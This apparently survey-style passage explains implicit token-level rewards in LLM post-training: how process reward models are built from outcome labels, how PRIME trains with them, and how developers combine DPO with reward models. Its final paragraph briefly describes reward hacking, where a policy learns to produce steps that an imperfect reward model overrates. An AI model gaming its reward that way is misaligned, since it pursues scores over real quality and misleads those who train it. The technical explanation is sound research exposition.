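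Implicit rewards have a practical advantage when training needs feedback on each step of a response, because they already contain a term for every token. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) used this to build a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, from nothing more than labels for whole solutions. If $o$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, the training loss in one version is

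$$-\,o \log \sigma(s) - (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big), \qquad s = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each term of the sum then serves as the reward for one token. Labeling individual steps brought no further gain, but sampling more responses per prompt generally helped.

PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) uses this reward model in online training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME maintains a policy and a separate implicit reward model. The policy generates several solutions to each problem, and PRIME uses their outcome labels, such as whether a final answer is correct, to update the implicit reward model during training. PRIME updates the policy using both the token rewards and the outcome, comparing each solution with the average of the others.

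This setting avoids several problems that implicit reward models have elsewhere. The reward model keeps learning from the policy's current responses, so it has less need to generalise to unfamiliar wording. The outcome labels add new information, which labels from a fixed reward model cannot. Since the outcome also enters the policy's update directly, mistakes in the token rewards do less damage. PRIME therefore shows that implicit rewards can be useful, but not that they rank as well as explicit ones trained on a fixed set of human preferences.

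The loss constrains only the sum of the token rewards, so a three-step solution with rewards of 1, 1 and 1 fits the outcome as well as one with 4, −2 and 1. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between training, which scores whole solutions, and use, which scores partial ones. It proposes learning the value of partial solutions instead.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents, which act over many steps. The paper notes that PRIME works only for tasks with binary outcomes. Its own reward model learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, using a DPO-like loss with the previous version of the policy as the reference. The model gives a reward for each action, and these rewards are used for reinforcement learning, the stage that DPO was designed to avoid.

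### How developers combine the methods

Developers of leading models have usually kept a separate source of reward. Swamy and colleagues cite the technical reports on GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 as examples of two-stage training, and describe OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on their own samples. These reports date from 2023 to early 2025, so they are a poor guide to the newest systems. They also don't show that developers kept a separate source of reward because of its ranking accuracy.

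Developers often don't have to choose between DPO and a reward model, because they can use DPO as the second stage, as Swamy and colleagues and Lanchantin and colleagues did. They can also mix kinds of reward. PURE, another method in the post-training survey, combines checked outcomes with learned token rewards, as PRIME does, but aims to limit reward hacking. When training adds up imperfect rewards for many steps, the errors accumulate, and the policy can learn to produce steps that the reward model overrates.
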